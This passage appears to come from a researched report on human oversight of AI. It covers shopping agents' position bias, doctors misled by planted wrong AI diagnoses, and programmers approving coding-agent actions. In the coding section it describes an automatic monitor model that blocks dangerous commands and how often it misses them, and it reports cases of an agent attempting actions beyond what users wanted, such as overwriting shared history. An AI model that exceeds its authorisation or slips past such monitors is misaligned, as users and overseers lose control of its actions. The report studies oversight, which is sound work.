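Newer models have replaced all of those in the restaurant market and in the table above, so the figures describe agents that few people would use today. A later version of *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues) tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, which are no longer the newest models either. The shop's endorsement still helped a product, the "Sponsored" tag still hurt it, and position still mattered, though its effect differed between models. These agents did better than earlier ones on simple tasks with one clearly best product.

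*Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared five language models with records of human shoppers over 7,000 sessions. The agents looked at more listings than people do, and a low rank deterred them less. Position affected the final choice mainly when the model ran at low reasoning effort, which may explain part of GPT-5's poor result in the restaurant market. A customer's exposure to position bias therefore depends on a setting that her provider may have chosen to save money.

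Small models from 2026 can still be very easy to sway. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) describes tests in which GPT-5.4 mini and nano chose between pairs of software tools, such as weather services, based on their listings. Adding praise to a listing raised its share of the choices by about 43 percentage points. When the two listings were identical, the first one's share was about 72 points higher. A warning in the instructions changed the behaviour of only one of five models.

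*Overwhelmed by Choice* (Lin, Seth and colleagues, 2026) studied long lists directly, using questions with one correct answer instead of products. Accuracy fell as the number of candidate answers rose from 5 to 160, and it fell most when the correct answer came late in the list. Adding thousands of words of irrelevant text did not have the same effect, so the difficulty comes at least partly from comparing many candidates, not just from reading a long document. Most of the models tested were small and open, but accuracy also declined in a strong commercial one. Two simple remedies each recovered about 20 percentage points of accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B at 160 candidates. One split the list into small groups and then compared the winners, and the other repeated the question with the list in different orders and combined the answers.

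These newer tests make it likely that today's best agents are less sensitive to position than those of 2025, at least when they have time to reason. But none of the tests repeats the restaurant market, where agents had to search, send messages and wait for proposals, so it is not known whether today's best agents would still do worse with 100 restaurants than with 3.

### What the customer could have noticed

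Some of the losses in the restaurant market would have been easy to spot. In the example with the flautas, an order that meets every requirement at the average price has a utility of $11, and a bargain might raise that to $14. Overpaying is therefore unlikely to explain why Claude Sonnet 4 lost two thirds of its customers' welfare. More probably, many of its orders lacked a required dish or amenity, or were never completed. A customer who compared the order with her request before paying would have caught these mistakes without any special skill.

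*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 language models the same 3,600 choices between real New York hotels, with the kind of details and prices a booking site shows. Five small or old models nearly always chose the hotel listed first. The others responded to both price and quality but weighted them very differently. In choices between two hotels, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night, and the small model Phi-4 Mini at $393. Models in the same family also differed. At a rate of about $250 a night, GPT-5.4's choices implied that an extra point in the review score was worth $107, while those of GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest version, implied $500.

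A customer who gets the $393 room sees a good hotel with excellent reviews and finds no sign of a mistake on her receipt. The room may be the right choice if she cares more about comfort than money. But the agent weighed comfort against price for her, and to learn how, she would have to see the cheaper hotel it passed over, for example through an audit of the offers she wasn't shown. If she states her preference at the start, she leaves less for the agent to decide.

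People may also fail to notice when their agent is weaker than someone else's. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, staff let Claude agents trade their belongings in four separate markets. In two of these, every agent ran on the large model Opus, and in the other two some ran on the smaller Haiku. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, the stronger models got better terms and the people who lost out did not notice. They saw their completed trades but had no way to compare them with what Opus would have negotiated.

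A provider could offer a check that runs the same request several times, with the offers in a different order each time. This requires no knowledge of hotels or restaurants. If the choice changes, the order influenced it. An agent that makes the same choice every time may still have a consistent bias, for example towards expensive rooms.

A customer usually loses little by switching off a shopping agent, but has no particular reason to do so as long as each purchase looks reasonable.

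### When the assistant narrows the choice

Some commercial assistants, such as Amazon's Rufus, recommend products and leave the choice to the customer. Meta's Muse can find a product and buy it once the customer approves. Choosing from recommendations gives the customer more control but doesn't always lead to a better product. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that a perfectly accurate shortlist of two can leave some buyers worse off than having no assistant.

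In the model, people pay too much attention to whichever difference stands out. Suppose a premium policy is worth £100 a month to the tenant and costs £60, and the website's only alternative is a basic policy worth £40 that costs £30. The gap in quality (60%) stands out more than the gap in price (50%), so she buys the premium policy and is £40 better off. Now an assistant finds a third policy, worth £90 and costing £51, and competition lowers the price of the premium one to £58. The assistant correctly shows her these two as the best. The premium policy would now leave her £42 better off and the new one £39, but the new policy's 12% saving stands out more than its 10% loss of quality. If she gives price enough extra weight, she takes the new policy and ends up £1 worse off than before, even though the premium policy was on the screen and had become cheaper. Guo and colleagues derive this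 from a theory of attention and did not test it on shoppers, and in their model some buyers can lose even when buyers as a whole gain.

In this model, an agent that picked the best policy would spare the tenant her mistake. In *Give Me a Choice*, Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) studied what happens to people when an AI leaves them almost no choice. They asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone. Each person watched ten short videos that ended with the drone in trouble, such as a low battery or strong wind. The screen then listed six possible actions, such as landing or flying higher. Depending on the group, the person could choose any of the six, or the AI greyed out some and left four, two or only one.

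People who could select only one action made the most accurate decisions, because that action was always the right one. They also felt less autonomous and found the task less meaningful than people who could choose between two or more actions, and the difference grew over the ten videos. Among people who had a real choice, those who felt more autonomous also decided more accurately. This is a correlation, and people who were good at the task may have felt more in control of it as a result.

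In the drone experiment, having just two actions to choose from was enough to avoid much of the loss of autonomy. A shortlist of three insurance policies may therefore feel like a free choice even if the assistant has removed several hundred others. Unlike a shopper with a shortlist, the drone overseers could see which actions the AI had ruled out. The experiment also kept the correct action available to everyone. If the AI had greyed it out by mistake, even an overseer who recognised the error could not have saved the drone.

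## Doctors who are given wrong AI advice

A drone overseer can't choose an action that the AI has greyed out, but a doctor who gets a wrong diagnosis from a language model can still write down a different one. She has the patient's history and can look things up. Several research groups have deliberately given doctors wrong advice to find out how often they reject it.

### Automation bias and sound reliance

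The EU's AI Act names automation bias, the unjustified acceptance of a machine's advice. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, aviation researchers described it first, and medical researchers later found it among doctors using decision software. It can lead a person to act on wrong advice, or to fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of software that reads electrocardiograms. When the software wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary drugs.

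A doctor can accept wrong advice without being biased or making an error of judgement. Suppose a system's diagnoses are right nine times in ten, and the doctor has no evidence of her own about a case. She does best to accept the diagnosis, even though she will be wrong in one such case in ten.

Suppose she notices a symptom that doesn't fit. How much this should change her mind depends on how much more common the symptom is when the system is wrong than when it is right. If it is three times as common, the odds that the system is right fall from 9:1 to 9:3, a 75% chance, and accepting the diagnosis is still sensible. If it is twenty times as common, the odds fall to 9:20, a 31% chance, and accepting the diagnosis would be automation bias.

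In experiments, it is hard to separate errors caused by wrong AI advice from errors doctors would have made anyway. In a simulation with trainee radiologists, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) counted automation bias whenever a trainee's answer matched the AI's wrong one, even if the trainee would have made the same mistake alone. A better method is to compare answers given after wrong advice with answers given after no advice. Some of the best-known experiments instead compare wrong advice with correct advice, so their results combine the harm of being misled with the loss of useful help.

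### A trial with physicians trained in AI

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as well as the usual reference sources. The researchers left ChatGPT's recommendations unmodified for half of the physicians. For the other half, they put deliberate errors into the recommendations on three of the six cases.

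Three reviewers, who did not know which group a physician was in, scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians given sound advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The researchers scored each physician's first-choice diagnosis separately. According to the trial's registry entry on MedPath, the best diagnosis earned full marks and a reasonable alternative earned half. On this measure, the group given sound advice scored 90.5% and the group given flawed advice scored 76.1%.

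These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's cases came with sound advice. If those physicians did as well on the three cases with sound advice as the first group did overall, they averaged about 62% on the three with flawed advice, a drop of 23 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The others can't have been misled by advice they didn't read, so the drop among those who did read it was probably closer to 33 points.

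However, the trial had no group without ChatGPT, so the 62% may be well below what these physicians would have scored with reference books alone, or about the same. It also had no group of untrained physicians, so it shows that 20 hours of training did not prevent the problem, but not whether the training reduced it. And with errors in half the cases, the advice was probably much less reliable than the physicians had reason to expect, so some of them may have been reasonable to rely on it as much as they did.

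Evidence from real consultations is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors whose patients had used a chatbot called PreA with notes by doctors working without it. An automatic classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart, and the researchers found no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is good evidence that the doctors did not copy the chatbot's assessments wholesale. But it is weak evidence of what they do when an assessment is wrong, because copying would barely change the notes if the chatbot mostly writes what the doctor would have written anyway.

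### How much experience protects

The most commonly cited earlier experiment is by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Beside each image they saw a suggested rating, which they believed came from a new AI product but which the researchers had simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

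*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment that does include a comparison without AI. Nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), once with the AI's marks and once without. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless variation as a possible aneurysm.

The table shows the results of both experiments by level of experience. The last two columns show how often readers rated a scan as unremarkable when the AI raised a false alarm.

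| Reader's experience | Mammograms rated correctly, correct suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated unremarkable, no AI | Brain scans rated unremarkable, false AI alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The accuracy gap between the least and most experienced mammogram readers is less than three percentage points when the AI's suggestions are correct and 26 points when they are wrong. A hospital whose AI is nearly always right would therefore have trouble telling from its results which radiologists could catch the AI's mistakes.

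Even the very experienced readers misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions, while false alarms on the brain scans did not affect their ratings at all. Each brain scan figure rests on only 30 readings, so the lack of any effect may be partly luck. The tasks also differ. A mark on a brain scan points to a spot that an expert can inspect and dismiss, whereas a BI-RADS rating sums up a whole image, and there is no sharp boundary between neighbouring categories. The inexperienced readers' 40-point drop on the brain scans is the clearest evidence of automation bias in these trials, because they had done much better on the same scans without help.

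### Checking figures in company reports

People outside medicine also miss errors in AI suggestions. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) paid 2,784 online workers to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure supposedly extracted by an AI, and had to say whether the figure was correct. Here too, the researchers had prepared the "AI" figures themselves. They scored only the answers for the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

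The workers judged about two thirds of the figures correctly, not far above the 57% they would have scored by rejecting every figure. Their accuracy depended mostly on the kind of error. They caught 82% of spelling slips, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for counting emissions. They did even worse on one table where it took specialist knowledge to see why the AI's figure was correct, and only 21% accepted it.

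Half the workers could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of their £1.95 pay, if their accuracy was among the top 10%. The bonus made no meaningful difference. It may have been too small, but if the main obstacle was that workers didn't know the rules, a larger bonus might not have helped much either.

Some workers also had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one. This extra effort made them reject fewer figures than the others did, so they missed more errors but also accepted more correct figures. Their accuracy was no lower (68%, against 66% for the others), so making rejection more work need not make people worse overseers overall.

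About 1,200 of the workers had answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week earlier. The more sceptical workers were more accurate because they missed fewer errors, although they also rejected more correct figures. Beck and colleagues suggest considering these attitudes when choosing reviewers.

But how much scepticism helps depends on how often the AI is wrong, and in this experiment it was wrong more than half the time. Suppose scepticism makes a reviewer 10 percentage points more likely to catch a wrong suggestion and 5 points more likely to reject a correct one. If 400 of 700 suggestions are wrong, as in the experiment, she catches 40 more errors and rejects 15 more correct suggestions. If only 35 are wrong, she catches three or four more errors and rejects 33 more correct suggestions.

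### People with AI compared with AI alone

The experiments with planted errors don't show whether people and AI do better together over a normal mix of cases. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments on this question. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination improved on people alone when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

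Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis*, by the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), repeats the analysis for generative AI, which produces text and images. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the results, and had included 420 papers by October 2026. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, so the average person with AI would beat about 70% of people without it. But people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. In the 2024 analysis, this gap was 0.23.

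Only 54 experiments measured the AI on its own, and the gap shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the combination of person and AI, because it is compared with whichever of the two scored higher alone, and luck tends to inflate the higher of two scores, as in the optimizer's curse. This probably explains only a small part of the gap. The wide variation between experiments matters more in practice, because it makes the average a poor guide to what would happen in any particular hospital.

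In an earlier trial, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), physicians with access to GPT-4 did not do significantly better than physicians with conventional resources, even though GPT-4 did better on its own. The physicians made too little use of good advice, which is the opposite of automation bias.

### When the AI is much better than the doctor

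A doctor who overrides a much more accurate system will often replace a correct diagnosis with a wrong one. This is a serious argument against relying on overrides, and recent results strengthen it. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study in *Science* of a system named MAI-DxO. The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) explains that the system simulates a panel of medical experts working through a case step by step. It decides what to ask the patient, which examinations and tests to order, and how to revise its working diagnosis after each result.

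EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians diagnosed 36% correctly with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

Suppose one of these physicians reviews the system's diagnoses in 100 of the hard cases and replaces any she thinks wrong with her own. The system has got 17 wrong. If she notices half of these errors and her own diagnosis is right 36% of the time, she corrects three. But if she also overrides just 5% of the 83 correct diagnoses, she replaces four correct diagnoses with wrong ones. To do more good than harm, she must override less than 4% of the correct diagnoses. Even if she noticed every error, she would correct only six,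 and the limit would rise to about 7%. These figures probably overstate how many errors she would correct, because the cases the system gets wrong are likely to be harder than average for her too.

The balance of benefit and harm changes if a physician responds to her doubts by ordering another test. A needless test costs money, takes time, and sometimes carries a risk, but it does not replace a correct diagnosis with a wrong one. Another test makes most sense before a treatment that would be dangerous if the diagnosis were wrong, such as major surgery. To order one, the physician only needs to recognise that a case is doubtful, which is easier than solving it.

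A doctor can also supply facts that the system lacks. In the benchmark, MAI-DxO could request any information about a case. On a ward, a patient may forget to mention a drug, or a nurse may attach a test result to the wrong record, and the person at the bedside has the best chance of noticing. Even when the diagnosis is correct, the choice of treatment also depends on the patient's preferences. Two patients with the same cancer may reasonably choose differently between a longer life and fewer side effects, and a doctor can check whether the recommended treatment matches what her patient wants.

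A hospital can also compare the system's diagnoses with what later happened to the patients. A system that averages 83% could still do worse than doctors for some group of patients, such as those with a particular rare disease. For that group, it would make sense to let doctors decide.

EconoTimes notes that Microsoft compared the system with individual physicians, not teams of specialists, and that a simulation cannot show whether patients would be better off. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which researchers will compare the system's assessments of real patients with physicians' independent assessments.

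In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, switching off ChatGPT would have done little harm, because the physicians had their usual references and about 30% of them never consulted it. But if a hospital came to depend on a system like MAI-DxO for its hardest cases, and the benchmark figures held in practice, shutting the system down would mean 47 more wrong diagnoses in every 100 such cases, unless specialists could take over.

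### Remedies and their measured effects

The safeguard with the best direct evidence is a second opinion from other AI models. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. As in the earlier trial, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light showing how three models from different families rated the recommendation's accuracy. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

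That is about half of the 14 points that physicians had lost to flawed advice in the earlier trial, though the comparison is rough because the two trials used different ChatGPT models and different physicians. The trial also can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. The physicians may simply have trusted the advice less when the light was red, without scrutinising it any harder. As with any second opinion from an AI, the light doesn't help if the other models make the same mistake as the first.

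Another remedy is to have the doctor write down her own diagnosis before she sees the AI's. None of the trials above tested this, but the aneurysm experiment suggests how much it could help. Inexperienced readers correctly rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable when working alone, but only 7 when the AI showed a false alarm. If they had written down their own ratings first and kept to them, they would have avoided all 12 extra mistakes. But readers who always keep to their first answer also ignore the AI when it finds a real aneurysm they missed. A first judgement is most useful for finding disagreements with the AI, which the reader then examines more closely. Writing down a diagnosis first also takes some of the time the AI was supposed to save.

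An AI can also do part of the work without recommending a decision, for example by listing the findings that count against each possible diagnosis. The closest evidence comes from the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task. Unlike the other remedies, dividing the work was associated with better results even when the pair was compared with whichever of the two did better alone.

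Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people gained more from an AI that explained its answers. Both findings are correlations across very different experiments, and they warn that other features of those experiments may be responsible. People may also gain more on average without getting better at catching errors, because an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. Beck and colleagues cite a study in which misleading explanations lowered people's performance even when the AI's suggestion was correct.

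The evidence on training is incomplete. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions recent work suggesting that doctors benefit more from language models if they have had some AI training. That is compatible with the trial by Qazi and colleagues, since training may teach doctors to make better use of good advice but not to recognise bad advice.

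More time helped only a little, if at all. The workers who checked emissions figures spent an average of 54 seconds on tables with a wrong figure and 55 seconds on the others, so they did not seem to slow down when there was an error. Time and accuracy were almost uncorrelated before adjustment. After adjusting for age, attitudes and other differences, Beck and colleagues found that slower workers were more accurate and missed fewer errors, but also rejected more correct figures. Extra time is useful to someone who knows what to look for, such as a doctor who can use it to look up a drug interaction, but it would not have taught these workers the accounting rules.

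### Skills an overseer needs

Subject knowledge has the most evidence behind it as a way to help people catch wrong AI advice. Radiologists who resisted wrong suggestions had more of it than those who followed them, and workers caught the emissions errors they knew enough about the subject to recognize. The knowledge has to be about the particular task, since a person can see that a figure breaks an accounting rule without understanding language models. Doctors may lose this knowledge if AI does most of the work for years.

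An overseer must also be able to reach her own judgement, which is harder than following someone else's argument. The inexperienced readers of the brain scans could do this reasonably well when they worked alone, but most of them stopped judging for themselves once the AI had marked the scan. Employers should therefore test staff with some wrong advice mixed in, as well as unaided, and keep the test results separate from real patients' records.

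A doctor who knows how a system typically fails knows where to look for errors. An overall accuracy figure is of limited use because it is the same for every case. It is more useful to know, for example, that a system often confuses two diseases with similar early symptoms. Overseers don't always learn how a system fails from experience. In the emissions experiment, workers whose first three figures were all wrong were no better at judging later figures than workers whose first three were all right, perhaps because many in the first group never noticed the errors.

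Finally, the doctor must be willing to override the system, because her knowledge adds nothing if she always defers. This willingness is only useful together with the other skills, since overriding freely without knowing more than the system makes its results worse. If the system is right 83% of the time, she should probably override it rarely, and mostly when she can point to a specific fact that it has missed or got wrong.

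## Programmers who approve the actions of coding agents

A programmer who uses a *coding agent* may face hundreds of decisions a day, nearly all of them trivial, while a doctor who doubts an AI's diagnosis can stop and think about that one case. A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act on a computer. The programmer gives it a task, such as fixing a bug that sometimes makes an online shop charge customers twice. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses the result to choose its next action. This continues until the model reports that it has finished or the programmer interrupts it.

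To fix the double charge, the agent might search for the payment code, read four files, edit two of them, install a missing package and run the shop's tests. Programmers keep old versions of their code, so they can easily undo an edit. But a *shell command*, a text instruction to the operating system, can delete the customer database or send a password to another computer, and restoring the old code doesn't undo either.

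Coding agents therefore often ask for permission before they act. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before every file change and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that this meant users could not start a large task and walk away. Each request is a gate, in Baum and Laux's terms, and the agent waits while the programmer is away.

### Many easy decisions

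Suppose a programmer gets 200 approval requests a day and spends 20 seconds on each, or 67 minutes in total. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, which is four hours per working day. At that rate, a request would arrive every 72 seconds, and answering them would take more than a quarter of her time with the agent. If she glanced at each request for two seconds and clicked "yes", she would need only seven minutes, and on most days nothing bad would happen.

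Programmers can easily judge most of the requests that coding agents make, such as whether to run the tests, but a dangerous command may come after fifty harmless ones and look much like them. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. One interviewee said that having to click something every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster". Of the survey respondents who answered the questions on permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they had become less careful over time, and 21% said they approved by default. People tend to describe their own behavior favorably, so the true figures may be worse.

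Programmers who check a coding agent's code carefully don't necessarily check its actions carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reading the finished code doesn't replace checking the actions, because a command that deletes files elsewhere on the computer may leave no trace in the code.

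Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Of the developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. Developers who approve freely may run into more problems, which is a likelier explanation than awareness making people careless.

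### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

The best data on how habits change with experience come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of Claude Code use in late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Interruptions also became more common. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks something or is interrupted.)

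Anthropic's interpretation is that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. The most common reason for interrupting, in 32% of cases, was to correct the agent or give it technical information it lacked, which is hard to do without following the work.

The other interpretation is that people get careless. The increase in interruptions is weaker evidence against this than it looks. A user who approves every step can object by refusing a request. Once she turns the requests off, she can only object by interrupting while the agent is working, so interruptions could rise even if she objects less often overall. Many interruptions also have little to do with oversight. In 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

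Anthropic points out that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start. It's unclear from the averages whether the users who stopped approving are the ones who interrupt. The Decoder read the same data more sceptically, noting that experienced users give agents more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

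Surveys and interviews suggest that both interpretations are partly right. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, where respondents could choose both answers, 69% said they interrupt or redirect agents and 40% said they let agents run with little active monitoring. The developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely watched agents in real time and mostly reviewed the finished work. They tended to give agents small, quick tasks, so there was little to watch. This fits Anthropic's finding that the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. But the longest turns, about one in a thousand, had grown to over 45 minutes, and a quick look at the end is a much poorer check on those.

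Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave coding agents more autonomy made up for it with other kinds of oversight. These developers also approved more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access.

### Watching without finding the fault

Even people who check the agent's work can miss its defects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent on several tasks, some with defects that produced no error message. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but often did not produce the evidence that would have exposed the defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found far more defects on some than on others.

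In the online shop, the agent may report that all tests pass. This proves little if every test makes a single payment, because the fault appears only when an impatient customer clicks the button twice. To find it, the programmer has to think of testing two clicks, and for that she needs to know how customers behave and how the payment system handles repeated requests. Reading more of the agent's output won't necessarily give her the idea.

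A clearer display of the agent's work doesn't solve this either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and became more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

### What acceptance rates can show

In 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that the figure was 97% by August and described this as a sign that many people click through without reading.

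Programmers may well approve requests without reading them, but the acceptance rate can't show this. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A perfect reviewer accepts 99.5% of the requests, and someone who never reads anything accepts 100%. A third programmer refuses 30 harmless requests because she prefers a different package, and approves all five dangerous ones. Her acceptance rate is 97%, so she looks more careful than the perfect reviewer. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. Users probably read plans more closely than individual requests, but a plan also contains more to disagree with.

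To measure how well people check requests, researchers need some that they know to be dangerous. Anthropic commissioned a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. During each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% among those who saw it early in a session and about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

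The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a programmer whose database is at risk. This may explain much of the low overall figure, but it explains the decline less easily, because the stakes were just as low at the start of a session. The decline is good evidence that the number of requests matters.

### Letting a second model decide

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval requests with an automatic check. File reads and searches go ahead without this check, as do edits inside the project, which the programmer can review and undo later. For nearly everything else, including shell commands, a second model checks whether the action is dangerous and whether the programmer authorised it. If this model blocks an action, Claude usually tries a safer approach or asks the programmer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude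 Code goes back to manual approval.

Auto mode blocked 89% of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed. If every command had needed approval from both, 89.6% would have been blocked, less than one percentage point more than with auto mode alone.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and profits when people let it work for longer, so it has an interest in this result. Its own earlier tests were less favorable. The check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do more than the user wanted, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff. At 200 actions a day, that is about one needless block a day.

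In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the second model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up" may want the agent to tidy some code, not to overwrite the project's shared history. The user knows what she meant, so she can judge this better than the model can, provided she reads the approval request. This may also be a reason for her to focus on the agent's plan, where she can correct a misunderstanding before it leads to fifty separate commands.

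Anthropic made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans in August 2026. By 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). New users no longer begin by approving each step, and the trend Anthropic measured in February partly reflects the earlier default. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on, themselves.

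### Sending only the riskiest requests to a person

A company could also sort requests automatically and show a person only the riskiest ones. If the programmer with 200 requests a day sees only the riskiest 10%, she has 20 to answer. At 20 seconds each, they take her less than seven minutes. If she still spends 67 minutes, she has more than three minutes for each request, enough to look up an unfamiliar command or check which database it would change.

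Whether this makes her work safer depends on how many dangerous requests reach her and how many of those she catches. Suppose she gets 4,000 requests in a month of 20 working days, and ten are dangerous. If she sees them all, assume she catches 14%, about the same share as Anthropic's testers. If she sees only 400, assume she catches 60% when she uses the extra time to check them and 14% when she doesn't.

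| Requests she sees | Dangerous ones among them | Share she catches | Dangerous requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,000 | 10 | 14% | 1.4 |
| Riskiest 400, good sorting | 9 | 60% | 5.4 |
| Riskiest 400, mediocre sorting | 5 | 60% | 3.0 |
| Riskiest 400, poor sorting | 2 | 60% | 1.2 |
| Riskiest 400, good sorting but no extra care | 9 | 14% | 1.3 |

Even mediocre sorting more than doubles the number of dangerous requests she catches, as long as she uses the time it saves to review the remaining requests more carefully. But she can't catch a dangerous request that the system approved without showing it to her. If she is no more careful with 20 requests than she was with 200, the sorting saves her an hour a day but makes her slightly less safe.

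An experiment with 113 people who were not software professionals gives some reason to doubt that people take more care when they get fewer approval requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had them supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked about every action. Another group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. The rules cut the number of requests from 18 to about 11, but the share of unwanted actions that people blocked was 20 percentage points lower with the rules.

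People had personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, so the automatic approvals were not the main cause. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", and then often said yes. They were also not reliably faster on the whole task once Yan counted the time they spent writing the rules. The groups' designs differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show why people with fewer requests approved more of the bad ones. Perhaps they assumed that their rules had already done part of the checking.

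Someone also has to check how well the system sorts requests. In the example with good sorting, one dangerous request a month is among the 3,600 automatic approvals. A programmer who reviews a random 100 of them has less than a 3% chance of finding it. A company with a thousand programmers could learn much more by pooling their records, but only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they logged or audited agent actions. Another method is to feed the system harmless imitations of dangerous requests, as in Anthropic's test, and count how many it passes to a person.

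The system should not judge risk by the type of action alone. Deleting a temporary file is much less risky than deleting the only copy of a database, though both are deletions. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission requests show whether an action can be undone, and how. This would help the system sort actions by risk and give programmers good reason to approve reversible ones quickly.

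### Twice as many changes to review

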